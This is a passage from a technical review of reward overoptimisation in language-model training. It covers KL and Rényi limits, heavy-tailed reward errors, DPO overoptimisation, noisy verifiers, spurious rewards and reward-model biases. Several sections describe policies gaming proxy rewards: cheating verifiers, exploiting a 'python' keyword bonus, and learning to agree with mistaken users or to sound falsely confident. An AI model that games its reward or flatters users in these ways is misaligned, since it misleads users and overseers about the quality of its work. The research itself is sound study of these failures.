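For the data half, M comparisons involve at most 2M responses. The data contain no information about any other response, so choosing one of those gives no average gain over μ. On average, at most 2pM of the compared responses suit the prompt. Let Z be the amount by which the best of these exceeds μ, or zero if none does. Even a policy that knew their rewards exactly could gain no more than the average of Z. Since exp(tZ) is at most 1 plus the sum of exp(t(R − μ)) over those responses, its average is at most (1 + 2pM) exp(t²σ²/2). Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives the earlier inequality with log(1 + 2pM) in place of K, and the best t yields σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

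A policy can come fairly close to this limit. Aouad and colleagues pick about √(2M) responses and have annotators compare every pair to find their complete order. The policy then draws about e^K suitable responses at random and chooses the highest-ranked. For large budgets, its gain approaches σ√(2 min{K, log(p√(2M))}), which is smaller than the upper limit by a factor of at most about √2. Random label errors of the kind described by the Bradley–Terry model do not change the form of the result.

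The practical advice is to let the divergence K grow in step with log(pM), so ten times as many comparisons would justify only about 2.3 more nats.

In this model, a shortage of data alone causes the gold reward to plateau rather than fall. The proof of the attainable gain uses each response's expected gold reward, given the comparisons, as the proxy reward. Under any policy, the average of this proxy equals the average gold reward, so stronger optimisation can never make the policy worse. The gold reward can fall only if the reward model's scores also differ from the expected gold reward given its data.

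The least realistic assumption is that rewards are independent. If they were, comparing two responses would give no information about a third, whereas a reward model is useful because it generalises. Aouad and colleagues use p to represent some of this generalisation, but nobody can determine its value from a real data set.

### Testing the bound

A 70-billion-parameter gold model labelled responses from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The proxies had 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, and M ranged from 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The researchers then scored 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts. They optimised both by best-of-N, with N up to 8,192, and by reweighting the same responses in proportion to the exponential of their proxy scores. For each proxy they recorded the highest gold reward at any strength of optimisation they tried, and fitted a + b·f(M) to ten such peaks.

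The table gives the share of variance (R²) that four choices of f explained, in four of the ten settings.

| Proxy, labels and method | √(log M) | log M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B, clean, best-of-N | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6B, noisy, best-of-N | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7B, noisy, best-of-N | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
| 4B, clean, reweighting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

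The predicted form, √(log M), fitted well in all ten settings, with R² between 0.947 and 0.992. In the noisy settings, the researchers drew each label at random according to the gap in gold reward, and 33.6% of the labels were reversed. The fits there were slightly looser but kept the same shape. The form fitted well even though the gold scores were not normally distributed; they were skewed towards low values in the four prompts that the researchers examined closely.

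The experiment is convincing evidence that additional comparisons bring steeply diminishing returns, but much weaker evidence that the gain follows √(log M) rather than log M. Over this range, the two are almost linear functions of each other. Log M fitted very slightly better with the smallest proxy and noisy labels, while the two larger proxies with clean labels favoured √(log M) by a statistically significant margin. But every fit had a free intercept and slope, so the experiment tested only the shape of the curve, not the predicted size of the gain.

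The predicted effect is small in any case. With p = 1, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the data limit from 3.77σ to 5.16σ, a factor of 1.37 for 500 times the data. N = 8,192 corresponds to a KL of about 8.0 nats and hence a limit of 4.0σ, so above about 1,500 comparisons the KL sets the upper bound. That bound alone gives no reason to expect the continued growth that the researchers observed. However, the gain that their constructed policy approaches does keep growing, from about 2.7σ to 3.6σ, and it stays below the KL limit throughout.

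The researchers increased M by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the smallest data set covered two prompts and the largest covered 1,000. The curve therefore reflects the benefit of more varied prompts as well as more comparisons. A developer who collected extra comparisons on the same prompts might gain less.

Most importantly, Aouad and colleagues trained no policy. Both methods choose among responses the starting model has already written, while reinforcement learning can move the policy towards responses that would not appear in 8,192 samples. Aouad and colleagues leave tests with policy training and human preferences to future work. Until someone runs those tests, log(pM) is a reasonable guide to how a KL budget should scale for best-of-N, but only a conjecture for PPO or GRPO.

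### When a limit on KL fails

The limit σ√(2K) assumes that rewards are normally distributed. Its proof requires the average of exp(t(R − μ)) under the starting policy to be finite for some positive t. That average is infinite for every positive t if the distribution is heavy-tailed, meaning the probability of a score above x falls more slowly than any exponential in x. Gold rewards may well not be heavy-tailed, but the proxy reward also contains the reward model's errors, which could be.

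If those errors are heavy-tailed, a limit on KL no longer limits the proxy reward. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that some policies then achieve an arbitrarily high average proxy reward at an arbitrarily small KL, with true quality no better than at the start. (Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.)

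For example, suppose the starting policy's proxy reward exceeds x with probability 1/x³. A new policy behaves identically, except that it scores above 1,000 once in a thousand responses instead of once in a billion. Its average proxy reward rises by about 1.5, with a KL of only 0.013 nats. If it instead scores above a million once in a million responses, the gain is the same and the KL falls to 0.00003 nats. With a light tail, where the probability of exceeding x is exp(−x), a similar gain would require a KL of about 1 nat at either threshold. If the extreme scores in the heavy-tailed case are errors, the average proxy reward shows a large improvement even though the policy answers almost every prompt as it did before.

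The theorem shows only that such policies exist. To find one, a training algorithm would have to come across the once-in-a-billion response and then reinforce it, and Kwa and colleagues agree that the outcome depends on training dynamics. They also prove that if the error is light-tailed and independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit, then average quality under the optimal policy grows without bound as the KL penalty weakens.

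In the tests done so far, current reward models seem to have light tails. Kwa and colleagues examined a 1.4-billion-parameter reward model and Starling 7B-alpha, using 30,000 sequences of random tokens and, for Starling, 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model. The scores were approximately normal, except for Starling's on random tokens, which were ambiguous. They also ran an automated search for texts that Starling would score too highly. A policy that used the best text found in 1% of its responses would have a KL divergence of about 13 nats and raise its average reward by less than 0.03. The search covered a tiny fraction of possible texts, so it does not rule out worse ones.

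But if the errors are light-tailed, the counterpart theorem seems to rule out the decline that Gao and colleagues observed. Kwa and colleagues think the decline occurs because errors depend on quality. In their example, true quality follows a standard normal distribution and the proxy is exact, except that responses within one standard deviation of the average receive a random error with mean zero and standard deviation 2. The proxy is then right on average at every level of quality, and no tail is heavy. Yet responses that score above 1 have an average quality of 0.74, while those that score above 4 average only 0.32, because nearly all the top scores belong to middling responses with large positive errors. Kwa and colleagues say that this average approaches 0 as the threshold rises. It actually starts to increase again and approaches 1, but their point stands, because the average would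 grow without limit if the errors were independent of quality.

Could a different limit do better than KL? Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, propose the Rényi divergence. For an order a greater than 1 it is

D_a(π ‖ π_ref) = log( average under π_ref of (π/π_ref)^a ) / (a − 1)

Raising the ratio to a power heavily penalises multiplying the probability of any rare response by a huge factor. In the example with the 1/x³ tail, the policy with a KL divergence of 0.013 nats has an order-2 Rényi divergence of about 6.9 nats. With the threshold at a million, the KL divergence is even smaller, but the Rényi divergence is about 13.8 nats.

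Zhang and colleagues prove that a limit on Rényi divergence caps the gain in proxy reward for a broad family of heavy-tailed rewards. They also show that the gain stays bounded under best-of-N for this family, as expected given that best-of-N can multiply a response's probability by at most N. However, both guarantees only limit the gain in proxy reward, and don't ensure that any of it reflects a real improvement in the responses.

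To test the idea, Zhang and colleagues had to make the tails heavy themselves. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy by GRPO against a small reward model and raised the size of each score to the power 6, 8 or 10, keeping its sign. At the power 8, a score of 2 becomes 256 while a score of 1 stays at 1. This doesn't change the order of the responses, so ranking accuracy stays the same. With the ordinary KL penalty, the gold reward (the score of a stronger reward model) did not rise consistently with the proxy reward. The two rose together more consistently with higher-order Rényi penalties. The pattern was similar when the researchers added heavy-tailed noise to the scores instead.

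Bounding the reward is a simpler solution. Kwa and colleagues note that it rules out this kind of failure, although clipping scores can introduce other errors when a response really deserves a very high reward. Verifiers that return 0 or 1 are already bounded, but *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) concludes that a KL limit keeps cheating rare only when the limit is small and the reference policy rarely cheats to begin with. If the reference policy fools the verifier once in 1,000 responses, a limit of 0.1 nats allows that share to rise to 3.7%, 1 nat allows 22%, and 7 nats allows 100%.

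### Methods without a separate reward model

Direct preference methods such as DPO give the policy no separate reward model to exploit, but the quality of its output also rises and then falls with more optimisation. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO and two related methods with different loss functions, IPO and SLiC, each at seven strengths of the KL constraint. They measured quality by how often GPT-4 rated the model's summary above the human one in the data set.

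For all three methods, this win rate first rose with KL and then fell. Under weak constraints, most runs performed best after only a quarter of one pass through the data. The smallest model moved furthest from its reference policy and its win rate began to fall almost immediately, while the largest model's win rate fell little or not at all under IPO. The pattern remained after correcting for summary length.

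Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL. A quadratic in d = √KL, which is close to their formula for best-of-N, fitted about equally well. The data thus support a win rate that rises and then falls as KL grows, but they are not precise enough to settle the exact shape of the curve.

Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline to responses that are missing from the data. DPO treats β log(π/π_ref) as the reward, and its loss depends only on the difference in this reward between the two responses in each pair. Suppose there are three possible responses, the reference policy gives the first two equal probability, and annotators compared those two twice, preferring each once. The loss is lowest whenever the first two remain equally likely. A policy that gives them 50% each is therefore optimal, but so is one that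 gives them 1% each and gives 98% to the third response, which no annotator saw. In a small artificial task with a single preference pair, all three methods shifted substantial probability to sequences outside the data.

Later work reports the same pattern and investigates how these methods limit KL as a possible cause. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) cites experiments by Tang and colleagues in which methods that learn from a fixed data set degraded more than methods that sample from the current policy, though both overoptimised. Differences in the coverage and quality of the data did not convincingly explain the gap. The importance-sampling paper hypothesises that a fixed data set regularises the policy poorly once the policy has moved away from the responses in it, and proposes reweighting the data to compensate. *KL Penalty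 Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) instead adjusts the strength of the KL penalty during training, and reports better peak performance than DPO.

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) argues on theoretical grounds that KL is too weak a constraint for DPO. It adds a chi-squared term, which penalises large probability ratios much as the Rényi divergence of order 2 does. In a constructed example with little data and one safe baseline response, DPO catches up with the baseline exponentially more slowly than the modified method, even when each uses its best penalty coefficient.

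## What happens when the reward is wrong at random?

Random errors in a pass/fail reward mostly slow training, as long as the verifier is still more likely to pass a correct response than a wrong one. A policy can learn even when many of these rewards are wrong. How much accuracy it loses depends on the length of training, the KL penalty, the model, and whether the errors affect each response separately or all the responses to a prompt together.

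### How much of the signal survives

Suppose a verifier passes a wrong response with probability ρ+ (the false-positive rate) and fails a correct one with probability ρ− (the false-negative rate), whatever else the response contains. Let r* be the true reward, 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one. A wrong response then earns ρ+ on average and a correct one earns 1 − ρ−, so in both cases

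average reward = ρ+ + (1 − ρ+ − ρ−) × r*

The first term is the same for every response, so it cancels when the training algorithm subtracts the group's average reward. The true reward remains, multiplied by

J = 1 − ρ+ − ρ−

J, which statisticians call Youden's index, is the share of correct responses that the verifier passes minus the share of wrong ones it passes. With a false-positive rate of 0.1 and a false-negative rate of 0.2, the verifier passes 80% of correct responses and 10% of wrong ones, so J = 0.7 and the average difference in reward between correct and wrong responses shrinks to 70% of its true size. An exact verifier has J = 1, a coin toss has J = 0, and a verifier that passes wrong responses more often than correct ones has a negative J.

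Gupta and Joshi collect error rates for real verifiers, and J can be calculated from these rates. On MATH-500, a benchmark of 500 competition problems, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, so its J is about 0.90. A language model used as the verifier rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones, so its J is about 0.50. Real verifiers' errors tend to depend on the form of the response, so J describes these verifiers only on average.

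### Slower learning, no learning, or collapse

GRPO also divides the rewards by their standard deviation, which the errors change too. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out the combined effect. Let p be the probability that the policy answers a given prompt wrongly. The verifier passes a share q = (1 − ρ−) − Jp of all responses, and the standard deviation of the rewards is σ = √(q(1 − q)). The average advantage is then Jp/σ for a correct response and −J(1 − p)/σ for a wrong one, a gap of J/σ. If one treats the policy as a simple choice between a correct and a wrong response, the policy-gradient update changes p at the rate

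dp/dt = −η × (J/σ) × p²(1 − p)²

where η is the learning rate. Every factor except J is positive, so the sign of J alone determines the direction. If J is above 0, wrong responses gradually disappear; at 0, nothing changes on average; and below 0, wrong responses take over. Rad and colleagues conclude that as long as J is positive, noise affects the rate of learning but not its fate, meaning that the policy would eventually become as accurate as with exact rewards.

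They estimate that training at J = 0.5 takes about twice as many steps. By their formula, this estimate holds for a prompt that the policy answers correctly half the time, if the two error rates are equal. On a prompt that it already answers correctly 90% of the time, the same noise slows training to about a third of its speed with exact rewards. Exact rewards would be nearly all the same on that prompt, so random errors greatly increase σ. The last few points of accuracy should therefore take longest to recover.

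To test the theory, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B by GRPO to write Python programs. They used 10,239 training problems, groups of eight responses and no KL penalty, and ran each setting five times for 1,410 steps. Unit tests gave the true verdict on each program, and the researchers flipped verdicts independently at chosen rates. Accuracy on 594 held-out problems started at about 12.8%:

| J | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Final accuracy | Change (points) |
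|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% | +8.0 |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 18.6% | +5.8 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 16.0% | +3.2 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 14.6% | +1.8 |
| 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% | +0.6 |
| −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.16% | −12.6 |

The direction of change matched the prediction in every setting, but the speed did not. With J = −0.1, the formula implies that the policy should initially decline at about 7% of the rate at which it improves under exact rewards, yet it lost nearly all its ability. Rad and colleagues suggest that some of the discrepancy comes from long responses. Their software gave zero reward to any response that exceeded the length limit, which added false negatives and lowered J further as the policy deteriorated.

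After two passes through the data, the noisy runs were still less accurate than the exact ones, so the experiment also can't show that noisy training ends at the same accuracy. Rad and colleagues say they are agnostic about where the curves would end.

### Are false positives worse than false negatives?

At J = 0.3, the policy gained 3.2 points when all the errors were false negatives and 1.8 when they were all false positives. Rad and colleagues conclude that false positives are especially dangerous. They connect the difference to their result for late training, where the share of wrong responses falls in proportion to 1/t² if there are no false negatives and 1/t if there are some. But that result suggests that false negatives do more harm, because the share falls more slowly when they are present.

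The main formula explains the difference better. The starting policy got 87% of its answers wrong, so a 70% false-positive rate corrupted most of the rewards, while a 70% false-negative rate affected only the rewards for the few correct answers. Across all answers, the verifier with false positives was right 39% of the time and the one with false negatives 91%, even though both had the same J. With the starting accuracy, the formula gives J/σ ≈ 0.68 for false positives and 1.56 for false negatives, compared with 2.99 for exact rewards.

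For a policy that is already right 90% of the time, the same calculation gives 1.76 with false positives and 0.68 with false negatives. So, at least when errors are random, false positives may do more harm than false negatives only on hard problems. But the formula doesn't explain the whole table. It gives almost the same initial speed for the J = 0.7 setting as for false negatives at J = 0.3, yet the policy gained nearly twice as much at J = 0.7. One likely reason is that the formula assumes very large groups. With 70% false negatives and a starting accuracy of 12.8%, only about 27% of groups of eight would contain any passes, and the policy would learn nothing from the rest.

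### A KL penalty makes the loss permanent

The claim that noise affects only the rate of learning holds only when training has no KL penalty. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, prove that with a penalty of fixed strength, random errors lower the accuracy at which the policy settles. As long as J is positive, the policy still ends up better than the reference policy, but further training doesn't raise it to the accuracy it would reach with exact rewards. Rad and colleagues reach a compatible result when they add a KL penalty to their equation.

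The reason is easiest to see without GRPO's division by the standard deviation. Ideal training with exact rewards multiplies the odds of a correct response by exp(1/β), where β is the penalty coefficient. Random errors reduce the average reward gap from 1 to J, so the factor becomes exp(J/β). If the reference policy is right 20% of the time and β = 0.5, exact rewards raise its accuracy to 65%, but rewards with J = 0.5 raise it only to 40%. Here the noise has the same effect as doubling β, so halving β would restore the 65%, but a developer would need to know the error rates to make that adjustment.

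Gupta and Joshi report that random flips lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points in El Mansouri and colleagues' experiments, depending strongly on the model. The experiments used a KL penalty and a fixed number of passes through the data, so the losses could come from slower learning as well as lower final accuracy. They also left out clipping, GRPO's limit on how far one update can change a token's probability. In a short additional test, restoring clipping raised the score under noise by about 6 points. The largest losses are therefore a poor guide to the effect of the same error rates in a standard GRPO run.

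### Errors that strike a whole group

J also doesn't measure whether errors occur together. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, studied this with MBPP, a set of short Python problems with three unit tests each. The reward was the share of tests a program passed. The researchers flipped test results with probability p in one of four patterns. They drew new flips each time a problem came up in training, and always evaluated the policy with the correct results.

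In the coarsest pattern, either every result for a group of responses flips or none does. A reward of r becomes 1 − r, which negates every advantage in the group. With A as the correct advantage, a response's average advantage is

(1 − p) × A + p × (−A) = (1 − 2p) × A

When both error rates are p, J equals 1 − 2p, and the average signal is multiplied by that factor. At p = 0.3, the signal is 40% of its usual size and still points in the right direction.

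If each response instead has its own chance p of being flipped, the average reward is the same as before, but errors can create a training signal where there should be none. For example, if all eight answers to a pass/fail question are wrong, an exact verifier gives each a 0 and the policy learns nothing. Flipping the whole group gives each a 1, and the policy again learns nothing. But if the verifier mistakenly passes only one answer, that answer gets an advantage of +2.65 and the others get −0.38 each. With p = 0.1, 57% of such groups contain at least one false pass. These false signals have no consistent direction, so they average out over many groups, but in the meantime they move the policy in random directions.

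The problem gets worse as the policy improves, because groups in which every response is correct become common. At p = 0.1, a group of 16 correct responses (the group size Plesner and colleagues used) has an 81% chance of containing at least one false failure.

The results for Qwen3 8B after training on 374 problems fit this reasoning. The scores below are the average share of tests passed on 90 held-out problems (with a small deduction for responses that contained no code block), together with the standard deviation between runs:

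| Pattern of flips (p = 0.1) | Runs | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 0.884 ± 0.013 |
| Every result in the group together | 6 | 0.883 ± 0.019 |
| One test, for all responses in the group | 2 | 0.881 ± 0.007 |
| All the tests of one response | 2 | 0.863 ± 0.012 |
| Each result separately | 2 | 0.852 ± 0.014 |

Errors shared by the whole group did almost no harm, while errors in individual responses lowered scores by 2 to 3 points. A second model, GLM4 9B, also did worse with errors in individual responses, scoring 0.835 and 0.864 in the last two patterns, compared with 0.884 without noise. Those two scores come from single runs, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

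### How much noise can a policy tolerate?

Plesner and colleagues tested whole-group flips most thoroughly. To avoid choosing a lucky moment in training, they averaged each run's score at two fixed steps near the end. Qwen3 8B scored 0.487 before training and 0.890 by this measure after training with exact rewards:

| Flip rate p | J | Runs | Late score | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
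| 5% | 0.9 | 3 | 0.882 | −0.8 (−4.3 to +2.7) |
| 10% | 0.8 | 6 | 0.884 | −0.6 (−3.0 to +1.8) |
| 15% | 0.7 | 4 | 0.885 | −0.5 (−2.7 to +1.7) |
| 20% | 0.6 | 4 | 0.884 | −0.6 (−2.9 to +1.8) |
| 25% | 0.5 | 4 | 0.876 | −1.4 (−3.5 to +0.8) |
| 30% | 0.4 | 4 | 0.870 | −2.0 (−4.2 to +0.2) |
| 40% | 0.2 | 4 | 0.806 | −8.4 (−13.1 to −3.8) |
| 50% | 0.0 | 4 | 0.355 | −53.5 (−107.3 to +0.3) |

With up to 20% noise, the average loss was under one point, but the intervals are wide enough to allow a loss of three or four. The intervals also cover only variation between training runs on the same 90 problems, and new problems would add uncertainty, so Plesner and colleagues decline to name a safe error rate. At 40% noise, the loss was clear by this measure, but the policy could still find solutions. In a smaller set of runs, its best chance of solving a problem in one try fell from 81% to 76%, while its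 chance of solving it at least once in 16 tries stayed at 89%.

They also tried the noise on GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. Accuracy rose from 54.0% to 60.0% with exact rewards, 60.4% with 5% of rewards flipped and 60.3% with 30% flipped. Each figure is the best score from a single run, so the differences between these three results mean little. The researchers also changed the training algorithm for this test.

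Plesner and colleagues could not show whether false positives or false negatives do more harm. When they varied the two rates separately, one random draw decided whether all the passes in a group became failures, and another decided whether all its failures became passes. If both changes happened, the advantages reversed. If only one did, all the rewards in the group became equal and the policy learned nothing from it. Swapping the two rates therefore does not change the probability of either outcome. Gupta and Joshi cite the paper as advising developers to prioritize precision, meaning that the answers a verifier passes should be correct, but this experiment cannot support that advice.

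Whole-group flips resemble errors in the answer key, which affect every response to a question in much the same way. Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, flipped rewards question by question in mathematics, using PPO. According to Gupta and Joshi, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B on MATH-500 in this experiment rose from 4.82% to 72.02% when rewards were flipped on 40% of the questions, compared with 75.85% without noise. The policy thus achieved about 95% of the noise-free improvement at J = 0.2. The flipped questions pushed it towards wrong answers, but the other 60% outweighed them, presumably because the skills it learned on one question helped with others. With 50% of the questions flipped, it failed to learn, as the theory predicts.

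However, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed in the same study with only 30% flips. Since J is still 0.4 at that rate, the theory predicts slower learning and no collapse. The collapse may have happened because this model is fragile under reinforcement learning in general. In Plesner and colleagues' experiments, Llama-3.1-8B fell from a peak of 0.658 to 0.505 by the end of training even with exact rewards. Noise could turn such a decline into a collapse, but nobody seems to have tested this directly. For now, noise tolerance measured on a Qwen model is weak evidence about other models.

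Results with random flips are also a poor guide to training with a language-model judge. The two judges that Plesner and colleagues compared read each program and predicted whether it would pass each test. With the 30-billion-parameter judge, Qwen3 8B finished at 0.869, close to the 0.884 it reached with exact rewards. With the 4-billion-parameter judge, Qwen3 8B peaked at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652, even as the scores from the judge kept rising. Random whole-group flips did that much damage only when the flip rate was somewhere between 40% and 50%. Both judges passed more than 90% of correct outputs, but more of the smaller judge's passes were mistaken. The decline with the smaller judge looks like overoptimisation, although one run per judge is not enough to establish this.

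### Can completely random rewards improve a model?

If J = 0, the reward contains no information about correctness, and the policy should not improve. Yet *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reported large improvements from such rewards. According to Gupta and Joshi, training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards raised its accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, and the gains mostly disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer set of competition problems.

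Shao and colleagues attribute the gains to clipping. Suppose clipping keeps the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one between 0.8 and 1.2. Above 1.2, a positive advantage no longer raises the ratio, but a negative advantage still lowers it. Below 0.8, only a positive advantage has any effect. When random rewards make both signs equally likely, their effects cancel on average within the limits, and outside them the average effect is to move the ratio back toward the allowed range, as Plesner and colleagues show for 50% noise.

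This pull favours tokens that are already likely. A token with an old probability of 0.9 can never exceed the upper limit, because its new probability would have to be above 1.08, so the average pull on it can only be upwards. A rare token can cross either limit. Clipping could therefore strengthen a model's existing behaviour even though the rewards contain no information. Shao and colleagues argue that in Qwen2.5-Math this behaviour was reasoning by writing code, which tended to produce correct answers.

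*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) offers a different explanation, that the model had already seen the benchmark. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers repeated the training with random rewards, inverted rewards (0 for correct answers and 1 for wrong ones), and rewards for matching a wrong answer that the model often gave. On a new benchmark that the model could not have memorised, only correct rewards led to stable gains.

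*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) identifies layers in the network that seem to switch the model from reasoning to recalling memorised answers. But the analysis assumes that every question the model got wrong before training and right afterwards had leaked into its earlier training data. Some of these questions may instead have become easier for the model, so the study is not independent evidence that memorisation caused the gains.

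*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes both explanations. As Gupta and Joshi summarise it, the paper finds that the bias from clipping is too small to teach the model anything, and that sufficiently strong models outside the Qwen family can also gain from random rewards. It argues that clipped updates under random rewards mainly change the policy's entropy, or how widely it spreads its probability over possible responses. The researchers believe that their training data do not overlap with Qwen2.5-Math's, because the sources listed for that model do not include their datasets. Even without overlap, the model could have memorised the test problems. The gains in other model families are a more serious challenge to the contamination explanation, since the best evidence for it comes from Qwen.

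Shao and colleagues also reported gains from incorrect labels. Zhu and Kang (2026) replied in *Noisy Data Is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. They used a model's own supposedly wrong answers as labels and found that 16.4% of them were correct. After they re-checked the labels, training only on wrong ones lowered the MATH-500 score by 9.0 points, according to Gupta and Joshi. Some of the apparent benefit of wrong labels may therefore have come from correct ones. This does not explain the gains from random rewards, which use no labels.

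Contamination best explains the difference between MATH-500 and AIME 2025, but it does not explain why a random reward would bring out a memorised answer. A drop in entropy could explain this, whether clipping or something else causes it. If a model's most likely answer is a memorised one, concentrating probability on likely responses would raise its score. To test these explanations separately, researchers would have to train several model families on random rewards, with and without clipping, and test them on problems written after all the models were trained.

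Random rewards did not produce comparable gains in the coding experiments. At J = 0, Rad and colleagues' policy gained 0.6 points. Plesner and colleagues' runs with 50% flips rose from a starting score of 0.487 to an average peak of 0.599, but fell to 0.355 by the end. Their reward was not completely random, because they never flipped the penalty for a response without a code block, so the policy could still learn to format its answer correctly.

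The gains on MATH-500 therefore don't justify using a less accurate verifier. Even there, correct rewards added 7.7 points more than random ones.

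## What happens when the reward model has a systematic bias?

A systematic bias can damage a policy far more than equally frequent random errors, because the policy can learn to produce the feature that earns the undeserved reward. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) rewarded every response that contained the word "python". The policy's arithmetic accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct verifier. Other biases do little harm, and policies never discover some of them. The harm depends largely on how often the policy already produces the rewarded feature, and on whether that feature usually appears in good responses or bad ones.

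### Biases in current reward models

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) measured the biases of five public reward models. Four are recent, including Skywork-Llama-8B, which led the RewardBench 2 ranking at the time. The fifth is an older OpenAssistant model built on DeBERTa, a small language model.

| Reward model | Prefers correct answer, short version | Prefers correct answer, padded version | Sides with a mistaken user | Accuracy lost to hedging (points) | Gap between first and last position (points) |
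|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 63.3% | 9.4 | 37.2 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 43.1% | 30.6 | 4.4 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 23.7% | 23.1 | 7.5 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 58.3% | 22.6 | 18.2 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 30.8% | 27.1 | 24.3 |

The length test used school mathematics problems. Each reward model compared a wrong solution with a correct one of similar length, and then with a padded version of the correct one, which averaged 477 words instead of 171. Padding made the DeBERTa model much more likely to choose the correct solution and the newer models less likely to. The newer models' developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for long answers, and they seem to have overcorrected and created a bias against long answers.

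To test agreement with the user, the researchers added a user's suggested answer to questions that each reward model had answered correctly without it. When the suggestion was wrong, the reward models adopted it 24% to 63% of the time. Some of these switches may reflect sensitivity to any change in the prompt, because the three Skywork models also abandoned the correct answer 4% to 16% of the time when the user had suggested it.

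Reward models also favour confident answers. Adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to a correct answer lowered its win rate against an unhedged wrong answer by an average of 22.6 percentage points. On multiple-choice mathematics, Skywork-Llama-8B preferred the hedged version of a wrong answer to the unhedged one only 0.7% of the time, although hedging ought to help when the answer is wrong. Training on such scores rewards a policy for sounding certain whether or not it is right.

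The position test listed the possible answers in the question, with the correct one either first or last. The table gives the difference in accuracy on mathematics between the two positions. The DeBERTa model favoured the last option and the others favoured the first, but the size of the bias varied with the subject: Skywork-Llama-8B had a gap of 24.3 points on mathematics and none on BigBench, a mixed collection of tasks.

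Finally, Fein and colleagues tested whether reward models favor the style of particular language models. They calculated how probable each response was under one language model compared with the median of nine others, and correlated this with the reward. The correlations averaged only about 0.1 in size but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some language models, which corresponds to 4–16% of the variance in reward ranks. Fein and colleagues suggest that this preference may partly explain why Malik and colleagues got better PPO results when the reward model and the policy came from the same line of models. However, the test does not control for quality, so if one model's style is typical of better responses, even an unbiased reward model would produce a correlation.

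The researchers measured the sizes in the table on responses they built to expose each bias, so the sizes don't directly show how much a policy would be harmed. In a best-of-64 test on school mathematics, correcting the length bias raised average accuracy only from 62.1% to 62.8%, presumably because a model's ordinary answers to one question differ much less in length than a solution and its padded version. Fein and colleagues didn't train any policies with reinforcement learning, which could push a policy towards more extreme lengths than it would ordinarily produce.

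### From a rater's preference to a policy's habit

A bias towards agreement can start with the people who label the data. Suppose raters see two equally good responses, one of which agrees with the user, and choose the agreeable one 60% of the time. A reward model that fits these choices exactly under the Bradley–Terry model gives the agreeable response a lead of log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Ideal training then multiplies the odds of that response by exp(0.41/β), so

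policy's odds = reference policy's odds × 1.5^(1/β)

where β is the KL penalty coefficient and 1.5 is the raters' own odds. If the reference policy chose the agreeable response 10% of the time, the trained policy chooses it 14% of the time at β = 1, 20% at β = 0.5 and 86% at β = 0.1. Strong optimisation can thus turn a slight preference among raters into a habit of the policy, even when the reward model has learned from the raters perfectly.

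A small bias matters most when responses are equally good, as in the example, or nearly so. *The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) analyses this mathematically. If a reward function changes by at most ε anywhere, the highest total reward a policy can expect changes by at most ε/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor for later rewards. But the policy that earns this reward may change completely. With two equally good responses and no penalty, any bonus for one, however small, makes it optimal to give only that response.

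A penalty makes the policy change more gradually as the reward changes. Xu proves that entropy regularisation, which rewards the policy for keeping its choices varied, limits the change in the policy to a fixed multiple of the change in reward. It also makes the policy's behaviour more random. The KL penalty has a similar effect in the two-response case. A bonus of 0.1 raises the probability of the favoured response from 50% to 73% at β = 0.1, but to over 99.99% at β = 0.01. In both cases the average proxy reward rises by no more than 0.1, so a developer who watched only that number could easily miss the change in behaviour.

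### Rewarding a single word

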